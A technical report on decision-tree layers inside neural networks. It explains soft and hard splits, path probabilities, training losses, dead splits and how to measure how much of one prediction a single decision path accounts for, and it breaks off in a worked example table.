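# Reading decision paths from differentiable decision trees embedded in neural networks

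## Decision trees, soft splits and paths

A decision tree is a predictive model that puts an input through a sequence of tests, called splits. The first split is the root. Each result of a split leads along a branch to another split or to a leaf, which holds the output the tree returns. The output can be a class, a number, or a probability for each of several classes. The route from the root to a leaf is called a path. People have long used trees on tabular data, such as loan applications, partly because they can follow a path to see how the tree reached its output.

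Neural networks offer no such route, and many attempts to explain them apply a second method to the finished model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with networks whose structure yields an explanation together with the prediction. A tree layer fits that description. It is a decision tree inside a neural network, with splits that gradient descent can adjust along with the rest of the network. But whether the explanation is correct depends on details of the splits that an ordinary tree does not have.

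### A path as an if-then rule

Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives a small tree for a bank's credit decisions, learned from simulated data. The root tests whether the applicant already has a loan with the bank. If so, the path ends in a refusal. The tree splits the other applicants on account balance, and those with less than 10,354.5 are refused. It splits the rest on age, and the bank approves those older than 26.5 and refuses the others.

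That makes three splits, four leaves and four paths, and each path can be read as a rule. The path that ends in approval gives the rule "if the applicant has no loan with the bank, has a balance of at least 10,354.5 and is older than 26.5, then approve". The conditions are joined with "and" because an input must meet all of them to reach the leaf. Each split sends an input exactly one way, so every applicant satisfies exactly one of the four rules.

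Three of the four paths end in refusal. A 22-year-old with a large balance and a 50-year-old with an existing loan are both refused, and only their paths show that the reasons differ. The path for the applicant with a loan never tests age or balance, so changing either would not change the refusal.

Every split in Marton's tree compares one variable with a threshold, written xⱼ > b in the notation of Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed models that combine trees and neural networks. An oblique split instead compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold, written w·x > b, where w·x is the sum of each variable multiplied by its weight. A path through oblique splits is still a list of conditions joined by "and", but each condition may involve every variable.

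### Why a hard split blocks gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each of its layers takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple non-linear function. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on known examples, and the gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation computes these slopes by starting at the output and multiplying together the slopes of successive steps in the computation, so a slope of zero at any step prevents the gradient from reaching earlier weights through that step.

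A hard split, one that sends each input wholly to one side, has exactly that slope. *Soft Gradient Boosting with Learnable Feature Transforms for Sequential Regression* (2025) writes a hard tree as a sum over its leaves,

f(x) = Σₙ γₙ · 1(x ∈ Pₙ),

where γₙ is the output of leaf n, Pₙ is the region of inputs that reach it, and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 for inputs inside the region and 0 for all others. Suppose the balance threshold in the credit tree moves from 10,354.5 to 10,354.6. Unless some applicant in the training data has a balance between the two figures, no output changes, the loss stays where it was, and the slope is zero. If an applicant does lie in the gap, that applicant's output jumps, and at a jump there is no slope to compute. Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001), in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*, accordingly conclude that standard optimization routines,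 which need smooth functions, cannot tune the parameters of such splits.

Conventional algorithms avoid the difficulty by searching for splits. The most widely used, CART (classification and regression trees), tries candidate splits at one node, keeps the best and moves on to the next node. As Marton points out, each choice is only locally the best, so the whole tree may be worse than it had to be. This is often good enough for a standalone tree, but it fails inside a network. A tiny change in a hard tree's inputs also leaves the chosen leaf unchanged, so the layers before the tree receive no training signal through it. Ji and colleagues give this incompatibility with gradient-based training as the reason ordinary trees cannot learn end to end with a network.

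### The gate

The usual remedy is to replace the step at each split with a curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. The standard choice is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 0 and 1 far out on either side. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, use it in this form:

g(x) = σ(β(w·x + b)).

This function is the gate. Here x is the list of numbers the split receives, w holds one weight for each of them, b shifts the point where both branches are equally likely, and β is a positive number called the inverse temperature. The gate gives the probability of taking the right branch, g(x), so the probability of taking the left branch is 1 − g(x). This convention holds from here on and matches the hard rule in *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024), which sends an input left if the split function is at most 0 and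 right otherwise. *Deep Trees* then replaces the indicator in that rule with a sigmoid.

The slope of the gate with respect to z = w·x + b is β·g·(1 − g). It is greatest, at β/4, for inputs on the boundary, and approaches zero for inputs that the gate sends almost entirely to one side. Inputs near the boundary therefore affect a split's training most. The small slope away from the boundary can also leave a split stuck. Frosst and Hinton found that some splits sent nearly all inputs one way early in training and stayed that way, so they added a penalty to the training to prevent this.

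The inverse temperature β sets how abruptly the gate changes. Medina-Chico and colleagues describe a soft split as a threshold broadened into a "splitting band". Inside the band, an appreciable share of each input goes to both sides, and outside it the split behaves almost like a hard one. The gate lies between 0.05 and 0.95 when z is within about 2.94/β of zero, so the band runs from −2.94 to 2.94 at β = 1 and from −0.29 to 0.29 at β = 10. As β approaches infinity, the band's width shrinks to zero and the split becomes hard.

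The sharpness of a trained split, though, depends on w and b as well as β. Doubling w and b has the same effect on the gate as doubling β, so gradient descent can sharpen or soften a split through its weights while β stays fixed. The gate's values on actual inputs are therefore a better guide to sharpness than β alone.

### Path probability and the mixture prediction

With soft splits an input no longer arrives at one leaf. It reaches all of them, in different amounts. The amount for a given leaf is its path probability, the product of the branch probabilities from the root down:

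In a soft decision tree, each split i sends an input x right with probability gᵢ(x) and left with probability 1 − gᵢ(x). The probability P_ℓ(x) that x reaches leaf ℓ is the product of the probabilities of the turns on the path to ℓ.

In a tree with a root gate g₁, a gate g₂ on its left and a gate g₃ on its right, the four leaves have path probabilities, from left to right, of (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂), (1 − g₁)g₂, g₁(1 − g₃) and g₁g₃. The first two add up to 1 − g₁ and the last two to g₁, so the total is 1. The total is 1 at any depth because each split divides all the probability that reaches it between its two children.

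Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, present the routing as a biased coin toss at every split. No coin is in fact tossed when the model makes a prediction. The network works out the average over all the possible outcomes:

ŷ(x) = Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) · Q_ℓ,

where Q_ℓ is the output stored at leaf ℓ. This average is the mixture prediction. Every step in it is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the gates, the leaves and any layers before the tree together. (Kontschieder and colleagues, like Medina-Chico and colleagues, let the gate stand for the left branch. Anyone who compares formulas or code has to swap g and 1 − g, and an oversight there reverses the meaning of every turn on a path.)

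Soft splits make the tree easier to train but weaken the if-then reading. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so every leaf contributes to every mixture prediction, and the conditions along one path no longer determine the output. This problem grows quickly with depth. In a full tree with eight levels of splits, a path involves 8 gates, while the mixture prediction involves 255 gates and 256 leaves.

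Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over the leaves gave marginally better accuracy on test data, but they used the leaf with the greatest path probability as the model's output because the explanation is then just the list of splits on one path. That path accounts for the whole prediction. Kontschieder and colleagues output the mixture prediction instead, so a single path accounts for only part of it, and the size of that part varies from input to input. The gates in the two models may be identical, so a reader cannot tell which case applies from a drawing of the tree with one path highlighted. Li and colleagues add another single-leaf scheme, which takes the likelier branch at each split. This greedy path takes less computation to find than the most probable path, and the two can end at different leaves.

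### Trees on raw inputs and trees on learned features

A tree can take the raw input x directly, such as the entries of a loan application or the brightness of each pixel in an image. It can also take a list of learned features h(x), which a backbone, the network layers before the tree layer, computes from x. The gate is then σ(β(w·h(x) + b)). The arithmetic of paths is the same in both cases, but the conditions on a path test learned features instead of raw inputs when there is a backbone.

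Frosst and Hinton's tree reads raw pixels. Each split has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be drawn as an image. Frosst and Hinton describe a low-level split in a tree for handwritten digits where 3 and 8 were the only remaining candidates. Its weights highlight the two areas where extra ink would close the open ends of a 3 and turn it into an 8. In a tree for positions from the board game Connect Four, the root separated games with pieces along the edges from games with pieces in the centre. These explanations depend on a person knowing what a pixel or a square on the board is.

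In the model of Kontschieder and colleagues, each split takes its value from an output unit of a deep image network. A path can still show that an input went right at the root and left at the next split, but "right" depends on a threshold applied to an unnamed number that many layers computed. Li and colleagues treat the choice of input as the choice of where interpretation starts, because the path does not cover what the backbone computes before the first split.

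A backbone is useful because it improves accuracy. Frosst and Hinton trained an eight-level tree on raw pixels, using only the true labels, and it classified at most 94.45% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.21% for a small image network. Trees that use learned features come much closer to the accuracy of ordinary networks. Li and colleagues cite a neural-backed decision tree, which replaces a network's last layer with a tree. It reached 94.82% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 94.97% for the unaltered network. They find this unsurprising because so little of the network has changed. This also limits what a decision path can explain, since the backbone still does most of the computation and the path doesn't cover that part.

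In either case, a reader can see which inputs each split separates and which classes remain possible on each branch, even without a name for the quantity the split tests. When the tree is built on a backbone, naming that quantity requires further evidence about the features.

### Where the designs came from

Soft trees are older than the deep networks that now contain them. In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, Jordan and Jacobs described an architecture in which small networks compete, dividing the input space into nested regions. They trained it by following the gradient of a likelihood. Its better-known successor, the hierarchical mixture of experts, described in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (1994), uses simple statistical models at both the splits and the leaves. Each leaf model, called an "expert", computes its own answer from the input.

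A second line of work began with ordinary trees. In *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, Suárez and Lutsko (1999) added soft splits to the structure of a finished CART tree, so that a point could belong partly to several nodes. They described the result as still easily interpretable. Two years later, in the paper with Medina-Chico, they were more guarded, saying that some interpretability is lost because no single leaf is solely responsible for a prediction. The later statement seems more accurate for any tree that outputs the mixture prediction.

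Kontschieder and colleagues then joined soft trees to deep image networks. Their model is a forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, so a path through any one tree accounts for only a fraction of the output. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, a version with seven networks left the right answer out of its top five guesses 6.38% of the time, compared with 6.67% for the best comparable network without trees. Frosst and Hinton returned to a single tree on raw inputs to make its decisions easier to explain. They made the tree more accurate through distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the outputs of a finished one.

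Li and colleagues sort the many designs since then largely by what their leaves contain. A leaf may store a fixed output that is the same for every input, which Frosst and Hinton call a "bigot", or it may hold a further classifier, as in the mixture of experts. Trees with classifier leaves are usually more accurate, and in the survey's own tests on CIFAR-10 they were better by a wide margin. But their paths explain less, because the real decision can be made at the leaf, so the if-then reading is strongest with fixed leaves. When Li and colleagues used an automated search to find the best tree with classifier leaves, the result was often a single branch, which is an ordinary classifier with no decisions to read.

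Recent work has also reconsidered whether splits need to be soft. Marton's GradTree computes its output with hard splits on single variables. It gets its gradient from a straight-through estimator, which keeps the non-differentiable step in the forward computation but still lets gradients flow backward (*Decision Trees That Remember*, 2025). *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) objects to using one function for the output and another for the gradient, since errors may build up over many training steps. Its alternative, DTSemNet, encodes a hard oblique tree as a network of standard units that plain gradient descent can train. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) lists further variants, including trees with more than two branches at a split and ensembles of gradient-trained trees. In a single hard tree with fixed leaves, one path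 determines the output exactly, as in the credit example. However, sigmoid gates are still the most common choice, so most tree layers that need explaining will be soft.

### Two questions about a path

People usually read a path to find out why an input got its output, or which other inputs the model handles the same way. The credit tree shows both. An applicant refused at the age split can be told the three conditions that led there. All applicants refused at that split form a group with the same grounds for refusal, separate from those refused over an existing loan. A leaf group is the set of inputs whose chosen path ends at the same leaf.

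In a soft tree, every input reaches every leaf to some degree, so inputs form groups only once a rule picks one path for each. Different rules can put the same input in different groups. The answer to the first question also depends on how much of the mixture prediction the chosen leaf supplies. With a backbone in front of the tree, a reader may be able to collect every image that ends at a given leaf and see that they belong together without being able to say what any split on the path tests.

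## Placing and training the tree layer

Design choices made before training determine much of what a tree layer's paths can explain. The tree's position in the network determines what the splits test, and the leaves and the connections around the tree determine how much of the output depends on the path. The gate and the training method affect how close each input comes to following a single path.

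### Where the tree sits

A tree layer can come first in a network, but it more often comes last. *The Tree Ensemble Layer* (Hazimeh, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2020) replaced the final dense layers of a small image network with a set of soft trees preceded by a single dense layer, which computes each of its outputs from all of its inputs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same (72.96%, compared with 72.78% before), and the number of weights fell from about 7.5 million to 0.9 million. However, the splits now test outputs of the dense layer, and each output mixes everything the earlier layers computed.

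A tree's splits can still be read in terms of the original features when the stages before it only shift, rescale or linearly combine those features. *Soft Gradient Boosting with Learnable Feature Transforms for Sequential Regression* describes a method that trains a matrix Q in front of soft trees, so that the splits receive Qx instead of x. An oblique split on Qx is still an oblique split on x, because w·(Qx) = (Qᵀw)·x, and anyone who has Q can compute the new weights Qᵀw. The same holds for batch normalisation, which Hazimeh and colleagues always put before their trees and which shifts and rescales each feature using averages from the training data. This conversion no longer works after a non-linear function.

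The layer of Hazimeh and colleagues can also go in the middle of a network. Its leaf outputs then feed further layers, so a path explains an intermediate quantity instead of the prediction. If paths are meant to explain the output, the tree should therefore come last, followed only by the function that turns scores into probabilities.

Even when a tree is in the right place, a connection that bypasses it can also affect the prediction. If a network adds a linear function of the features to the tree's output, two inputs can take the same path to the same leaf and get different predictions, and nothing on the path explains the difference. Popov, Morozov and Babenko (2019), in *Neural Oblivious Decision Ensembles for Deep Learning on Tabular Data*, used such connections throughout their model, NODE. It stacks up to eight layers of trees, and each layer receives the raw variables and the outputs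 of all earlier layers. The prediction is the average of every tree in every layer. On a dataset of particle-physics events, Popov and colleagues found that the early layers mainly supplied features, while trees in later layers contributed more to the final response. Only the first-layer trees test raw variables alone, so the easiest trees to read had the least direct effect on the output.

A network can also take its structure from trees but have no decision paths. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (Rodríguez-Salas, 2025) turns each branch of a trained forest into one hidden unit, connected only to the variables that the branch tested. The conversion discards the thresholds and the inequality tests, so a reader can see which variables belong to a branch but not which way an input would have gone at each test.

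### Depth, forests and leaves

Marton puts the practical limit for gradient-trained trees at about ten levels, because the number of parameters roughly doubles with each level. Training data become scarce at shallower depths. In an eight-level tree that uses its branches evenly, each split on the lowest level receives an average of one input from a batch of 128. The last conditions on a long path are therefore learned from the least data, which is a good reason to prefer the shallowest tree that maintains accuracy.

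NODE's trees are "oblivious", meaning that all splits on a level share one test. A six-level tree then has 6 tests instead of 63, and a path is a list of six answers, each of which means the same thing regardless of the earlier ones. This makes a single tree unusually easy to read but also weak, so Popov and colleagues combine many of them. Their default model has 2,048 trees of six levels, which gives more than 12,000 answers for every input.

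Forests trained by gradient descent need not be that large. On the pima diabetes dataset, Hazimeh and colleagues needed only 5 trees to reach an accuracy that took conventional gradient boosting more than 100. They attribute the difference to updating all trees together, whereas boosting adds one tree at a time and never revises it. A person can still read five paths. Marton's ensemble, GRANDE, gives each tree a weight that depends on the input, so a reader can at least start with the tree that has the most weight for that input. Speed is no longer much of a reason to keep a forest small. *Flexible Modeling and Multitask Learning using Differentiable Tree Ensembles* (2022) presents a method that computes the matching splits of all trees in one operation, which can make training on ordinary processors ten times faster for a forest of about 100 trees.

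When leaves do further computation, their predictions can contradict what the path suggests. *DecisioNet* (Gottlieb and Werman, 2022) puts splits between the blocks of an image network, so each branch contains further layers. The splits are trained to separate groups of similar classes, such as animals and vehicles. These groups don't overlap, so a wrong turn would normally guarantee a wrong answer. To avoid this, *DecisioNet* lets every leaf predict all ten classes. An image sent to the "vehicle" side can therefore still be classified as a cat, and the explanation could only be found in the layers at the end of the path.

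### Gates that reach zero

To keep inputs from reaching every leaf, Hazimeh and colleagues replace the sigmoid with the smooth-step function, which can give exactly 0 or 1. For an input with z = w·x + b and a chosen width γ,

g(z) = 0 if z ≤ −γ/2,

g(z) = −2z³/γ³ + 3z/(2γ) + 1/2 if −γ/2 < z < γ/2,

g(z) = 1 if z ≥ γ/2.

The cubic has zero slope where it meets the two flat pieces, so the whole curve is smooth enough for gradient descent. (Hazimeh and colleagues use the curve for the probability of going left, while this report uses it for the probability of going right.) Outside the band of width γ, a split sends an input wholly to one side, so the model can skip everything on the other side.

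The effect on paths is large. Hazimeh and colleagues trained a ten-level tree with 1,024 leaves and counted how many leaves each input reached. With γ at 1 or less, the average fell quickly to about 1, and they saw the same on all their datasets. When an input reaches only one leaf, the mixture prediction is that leaf's output, so the path accounts for all of it. Some inputs may still reach several leaves when the average is about 1, so anyone reading paths has to count the leaves for each input.

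The smooth-step function's exact zeros did little harm to accuracy. Across 23 tabular datasets, the smooth-step did better than the sigmoid on 7, worse on 7, and the same on the other 9. With trees ten levels deep, it also trained more than ten times faster, because training time with the sigmoid rose steeply beyond six levels.

NODE gets its zeros from entmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities and can set some of them to exactly zero. A setting α controls how readily it does so, and Popov and colleagues use α = 1.5. With two branches, whose scores are z and 0, the definition of entmax then works out to

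g(z) = ((z + √(8 − z²))/4)² for −2 ≤ z ≤ 2,

with 0 below that range and 1 above it. In NODE, z is the distance from the threshold divided by a scale that each split learns. The band therefore extends two scale units to either side of the threshold, and its width can differ from split to split. NODE also uses entmax to choose the variables in each test, which can leave a test with only a few variables or with one.

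Popov and colleagues compared entmax with softmax, which for two branches is the sigmoid. In predicting songs' release years, a one-layer model had a mean squared error of 77.43 with entmax and 78.41 with softmax. On a second dataset, Epsilon, the error rates were nearly equal, at 10.43% and 10.45%. Because they changed the functions for choosing variables and routing together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routing function, but it suggests that entmax's exact zeros need not reduce accuracy.

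Marton objects that the slope of entmax also drops to zero for inputs far from the threshold, so those inputs stop contributing to the split's training. He proposes a rescaled softsign, g(z) = ½(z/(1 + |z|) + 1), whose slope falls off slowly. He uses it only to compute gradients and routes each input to one side. It would be a poor soft gate for reading paths, because even at z = 10 it would send 4.5% of the input down the other branch.

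| Gate | Gives exactly 0 or 1 | Slope at z = 0 | Share sent right at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, β = 1 | never | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| Smooth-step, γ = 1 | from 0.5 either side of zero | 1.5 | 1 |
| Two-class entmax, α = 1.5 | from 2 either side of zero | 0.35 | 1 |
| Rescaled softsign | never | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The weights can stretch or shrink z during training, so these figures compare the shapes of the curves, not the sharpness of trained splits. A gate that can output zeros also doesn't always do so. *COMET* (2023), which uses a tree to choose among small expert networks, keeps the smooth-step gate and adds a penalty that pushes each input towards a single leaf.

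### Two losses for the same tree

The next choice is what to penalise. Let T be the target, with T_k the probability it gives to class k. For an ordinary label, T is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Let Q_ℓ,k be the probability of class k stored at leaf ℓ. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is −Σ_k T_k log Q_k for a single prediction Q. A soft tree has many leaves, and there are two ways to apply it. The leaf loss takes the cross-entropy of every leaf separately and averages the results by path probability:

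L_leaf(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓ,k.

The mixture loss averages the leaves first and takes the cross-entropy of the result:

L_mix(x) = −Σ_k T_k log(Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Q_ℓ,k).

The leaf loss is never smaller than the mixture loss. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. The function −log is convex and the path probabilities add up to 1, so for every class k

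−log(Σ_ℓ P_ℓ Q_ℓ,k) ≤ Σ_ℓ P_ℓ (−log Q_ℓ,k).

Multiplying both sides by T_k, which is never negative, and summing over the classes gives L_mix ≤ L_leaf. The two are equal when all the leaves an input reaches agree on every class with a positive target.

If an input goes half to a leaf that gives the true class probability 0.9 and half to a leaf that gives it 0.1, the mixture gives the true class 0.5 and the mixture loss is 0.69. The leaf loss is the average of the two leaves' separate losses, 0.11 and 2.30, which is 1.20. The second leaf is badly wrong, but the mixture loss largely hides this because the first leaf's prediction offsets the error.

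The gradients show the same thing. Suppose each leaf's probabilities come from adjustable scores passed through a softmax, as in the tree of Frosst and Hinton. Under either loss, the gradient for a leaf's scores is the difference between the leaf's probabilities and the target, multiplied by a weight. With the leaf loss that weight is the path probability P_ℓ. With the mixture loss and an ordinary label y it is

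r_ℓ(x) = P_ℓ(x) Q_ℓ,y / Σ_m P_m(x) Q_m,y,

which is the leaf's share of the probability that the mixture gives to the true class. In the example, the leaf loss corrects the bad leaf with a weight of 0.5 and the mixture loss with a weight of only 0.1. The leaf loss therefore pushes each leaf to predict well on its own for all the inputs that reach it, which is what a reader assumes when treating the chosen leaf as the reason for a prediction.

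The two losses differ most when the targets are uncertain, as they often are in distillation. Suppose the target is half "3" and half "8". The mixture loss is at its minimum if the input goes half to a leaf that predicts "3" and half to a leaf that predicts "8". This arrangement is about as bad as possible for the leaf loss, which is at its minimum only when every leaf the input reaches gives each digit a probability of one half.

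Frosst and Hinton's paper needs care here. Its equation 3, as printed, is

L(x) = −log(Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓ,k).

Every log Q_ℓ,k is zero or negative, and the other factors are never negative, so the outer logarithm applies to zero or a negative number, where it is undefined. The sentence that introduces the equation describes minimising the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by the leaf's path probability. That is the leaf loss, and deleting the outer logarithm gives it exactly. Changing the sign inside the brackets instead makes the formula computable, but minimising it would then increase the cross-entropy, because −log of the average cross-entropy gets smaller as the cross-entropy grows. Anyone who reuses code for this model should check which version it contains.

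The loss should suit the way the finished model makes predictions. Hazimeh and colleagues criticise Frosst and Hinton for training with all leaves but predicting from only the most probable one, because the deployed model then differs from the trained one. This objection applies more strongly to the mixture loss, because the leaf loss at least trains each leaf to predict on its own.

### Fitting the leaves in a separate step

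Gradient descent can adjust gates and leaves together, but Hazimeh and colleagues describe the deep neural decision forests of Kontschieder and colleagues as using alternating minimisation. Training alternates between adjusting the backbone and gates by gradient descent with the leaves fixed, and refitting the leaves with the gates fixed.

The second step needs no gradient or learning rate. With the gates fixed, the model computes the weight r_ℓ(x) for every training input and replaces each leaf's probabilities by

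new Q_ℓ,k = (sum of r_ℓ(x) over inputs labelled k) / (sum of r_ℓ(x) over all inputs).

The weights depend on the leaves, so the procedure repeats the calculation until the values settle. No repetition can increase the mixture loss.

This update also affects how to interpret a leaf's probabilities. Suppose three inputs each reach a leaf with path probability 0.5. Two are cats, with weights r of 0.8 and 0.6, and one is a dog, with a weight of 0.2. The update sets the leaf's probability of "cat" to 1.4/1.6, or 87.5%, although only two thirds of the inputs reaching it are cats. The average of the targets, weighted by path probability, minimizes the leaf loss and gives 67%. A leaf's probabilities therefore summarize the inputs reaching it under the leaf loss, but are more lopsided under the loss behind this update.

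### Splits that stop learning

A split is dead once it sends almost every input the same way, because its gate's slope is then too small for it to learn much. If a sigmoid gate with β = 1 outputs 0.999 for all inputs, its slope is 0.999 × 0.001, about 250 times smaller than at the boundary. The leaves on the rarely used side also barely train, because their path probabilities are close to zero, so there is no reason for the split to start sending inputs there.

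The penalty that Frosst and Hinton added acts on how unevenly a split uses its two branches. For split i, let Pⁱ(x) be the probability that x reaches the split. The average share that the split sends right is

aᵢ = Σₓ Pⁱ(x) gᵢ(x) / Σₓ Pⁱ(x),

and the penalty is

C = −λ Σᵢ [0.5 log aᵢ + 0.5 log(1 − aᵢ)],

where λ sets its strength. For one split with λ = 1 it is lowest, at 0.69, when aᵢ = 0.5. It rises to 1.20 at 0.9 and 2.31 at 0.99.

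The penalty can move a split that is already stuck because it uses logarithms. Suppose all inputs have the same gate value a. The penalty's slope with respect to a is λ(0.5/(1 − a) − 0.5/a), and the gate's slope is βa(1 − a). Their product is λβ(a − 0.5). The factor a(1 − a), which makes the ordinary gradient vanish, cancels, so at a = 0.999 the penalty still pushes the split towards the middle with a gradient of almost half of λβ.

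An even division makes less sense lower in the tree, where a split just above the leaves may have only two classes left to separate, in unequal numbers. Forcing that split to divide its inputs evenly would do harm. Frosst and Hinton therefore make the penalty's strength proportional to 2⁻ᵈ, where d is the split's depth and the root has depth 0. A level at depth d has 2ᵈ splits, so every level gets the same total weight. Deep splits also see few inputs per batch, which makes aᵢ noisy, so they average it over a span of training that grows exponentially with depth. They report much better test accuracy with both adjustments.

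Because the penalty favors an almost equal split of the data at the root, such a split is weak evidence that the data fall into two natural halves.

Gates with exact zeros need a different precaution. Hazimeh and colleagues prove that an input contributes no gradient to a split that sends it wholly one way, or to a leaf it doesn't reach. If a split sends every input wholly one way, aᵢ is exactly 0 or 1, so one of the logarithms in the balance penalty is undefined and the penalty can't help. Batch normalisation before the trees keeps z small and centred, which they found very effective at preventing zero gradients in the first few passes through the data. NODE starts each threshold at a value seen in the first batch and sets the scales so that the whole batch lies inside the band.

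Branch usage on held-out data shows which splits are dead. Three numbers per split are enough: the average probability of reaching it, the share aᵢ of arriving inputs that it sends right, and the share of arriving inputs whose gate value is between, say, 0.05 and 0.95. If many inputs reach a split and it sends 99.8% of them right, it is dead, and its condition can be dropped from every path that turns right there because it excludes almost no inputs. If hardly any inputs reach a split, the problem is probably in a split above it. An aᵢ of 0.5 is ambiguous, because a split that sends half the inputs firmly each way has the same average as one that gives 0.5 to every input and decides nothing. Both satisfy the balance penalty equally, and only the third number distinguishes them.

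### Training with hard routing

The remaining approach is to route each input to one leaf throughout training, so that the reader sees the same decision paths that gradient descent was improving. Marton's GradTree does this with straight-through gradients. In the forward pass, which computes the prediction, the model calculates a gate value and rounds it to 0 or 1. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the unrounded gate. For example, a sigmoid gate with input z = 0.4 gives 0.60, which rounds to 1 and sends the input entirely right, while the backward pass uses the sigmoid's slope at that point, 0.24.

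GradTree treats the choice of variable the same way. Each split has a score for every variable, entmax turns the scores into a sparse set of weights, and the forward pass keeps only the largest weight. Each split also stores a separate threshold for every variable, so a split that switches from age to balance doesn't carry over a threshold measured in years.

The mismatch between prediction and gradient can distort training. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* explains how this happens in regression trees whose leaves each hold a small model. Each input updates only the model in the leaf it reaches, but the update to the splits uses the outputs of all the leaf models. If a split later moves the input to a neighbouring leaf, that leaf's model has never trained on it and predicts poorly, so training tends to move the input back. Inputs keep returning to the same few leaves,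 and many others go nearly unused. This can also produce dead splits, even though every path is hard.

The remedy in that 2026 paper is to let the top k leaves contribute, starting with k at 2 or more and lowering it to 1 during training. At each value of k, the gradient comes from the same function that makes the prediction. The paper's regression trees were less accurate than TAO's on 60% of benchmarks when trained with straight-through gradients, but more accurate on 80% when trained with the top-k schedule. TAO is a method that tunes a tree one depth at a time. DTSemNet doesn't need the schedule for classification because its encoding of the tree is exact. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, mostly on tabular data.

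Random routing is a less promising way to get hard splits. The Gumbel-softmax method samples a branch during training and switches to the likelier one afterwards. When Popov and colleagues used it in NODE, the error rate on Epsilon was 19.8% with one layer and 30.8% with eight, while entmax stayed near 10.4%. Marton's plausible explanation is that a random turn at one split changes what every split below it receives. Gottlieb and Werman use randomness more cautiously, adding noise to each routing score and choosing between a soft and a hard forward pass with equal probability. They always take the gradient from the soft version. At test time, they remove the noise and make all routing hard.

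*Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (August 2026) describes a method that learns splits with a variable number of branches by gradient descent. After training, the method converts the result into a pruned tree that sends each input down one path. A reader should take paths from the converted tree and check that any reported accuracy is also for that tree.

### What to record during training

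Much of the information that a path explanation needs is cheap to save during training and awkward to reconstruct later.

- Save the gate's formula, which branch it refers to, and its final settings (β, γ or the learned scales), along with every split's weights and threshold.
- Keep every transformation applied before the tree. NODE, for instance, first reshapes each variable to follow a normal distribution, so a threshold of 1.0 means roughly the 84th percentile and has to be converted back.
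- Write down whether the deployed model outputs the mixture prediction or a single leaf, and which loss trained it.
- Log both losses on held-out data, whichever one the training uses. A wide gap between them means that inputs are reaching leaves that disagree.
- For each split, log the probability of reaching it, the share sent right and the share of inputs inside the band. Do this after every pass through the data, because a split that died early looks the same at the end as one that never had anything to separate.
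- Log how many leaves each held-out input reaches, or with a sigmoid gate the highest path probability, and keep the full distribution as well as the average.
- Note the strength of the balance penalty and how it changes with depth.
- If there are other trees or connections around the tree, store their contributions to the output separately.
- Keep the random seeds and the results of discarded runs. Marton restarts training from several random starting points and keeps the tree with the lowest validation loss, and the runners-up show whether a similar tree would have given different reasons.
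- Compute all of these figures on the final weights. Popov and colleagues and Marton both average the weights of five successive checkpoints, so the deployed tree may route some inputs differently from any tree that existed during training.

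## Extracting one input's path and measuring how much of the prediction it carries

Anyone with access to a soft tree's gates and leaf outputs can measure how much of a given prediction one path accounts for.

### The procedure

1. Run the input through the deployed model, with the same preprocessing and settings as in deployment, and save the output.
2. Record z = w·x + b and the gate value g at every split, including the splits that seem unlikely to matter. With a backbone, h(x) takes the place of x.
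3. Compute every leaf's path probability. Kontschieder and colleagues get all of them in a single pass down the tree from the root.
4. Recompute the output from the path probabilities and the stored leaf outputs, and check that it matches the saved output.
5. Choose a path by a rule fixed in advance, either greedy or most probable, and name the rule in the explanation.
6. Compare the chosen leaf's output with the saved output. Look at the probabilities as well as the predicted class.

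The recomputation in step 4 catches the most serious mistakes. If the two outputs differ, either the extraction code is wrong or something besides this tree contributes to the prediction, such as a second tree or a connection that bypasses the leaves. Checking that the path probabilities add up to 1 is not enough, because the sum is still 1 if the code swaps g and 1 − g at every split.

Recording every gate takes little computation when all splits read the same features, since one matrix multiplication produces all the z values. It still takes more than following a single path. Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht note that a reasonably balanced hard tree with I splits visits only about log I of them for each input, whereas deep neural decision forests evaluate every path. The extra computation is greater for the model in *Adaptive Neural Trees* (Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2018), which can have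 further network layers along its branches. Its "single-path" mode computes only the greedy path, so it does not give the probabilities of the other leaves. Getting them requires running the input again in "multi-path" mode, which averages over all leaves.

### A worked example

Suppose a tree with three splits and four leaves makes a yes-or-no prediction. For one input, the gate value is 0.45 at the root, 0.48 at the left split and 0.90 at the right split.

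| Leaf | Turns | Path probability | "Yes" at the leaf | Contribution to "yes" | Path probability, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left, left | 0.286 | 0.9 | 0.257 | 0.608 |
| B | left, right | 0.264 | 0.8 | 0.211 | 0.273 |
| C | right, left | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| D | right, right | 0.405 | 0.2 | 0.081 | 0.119 |

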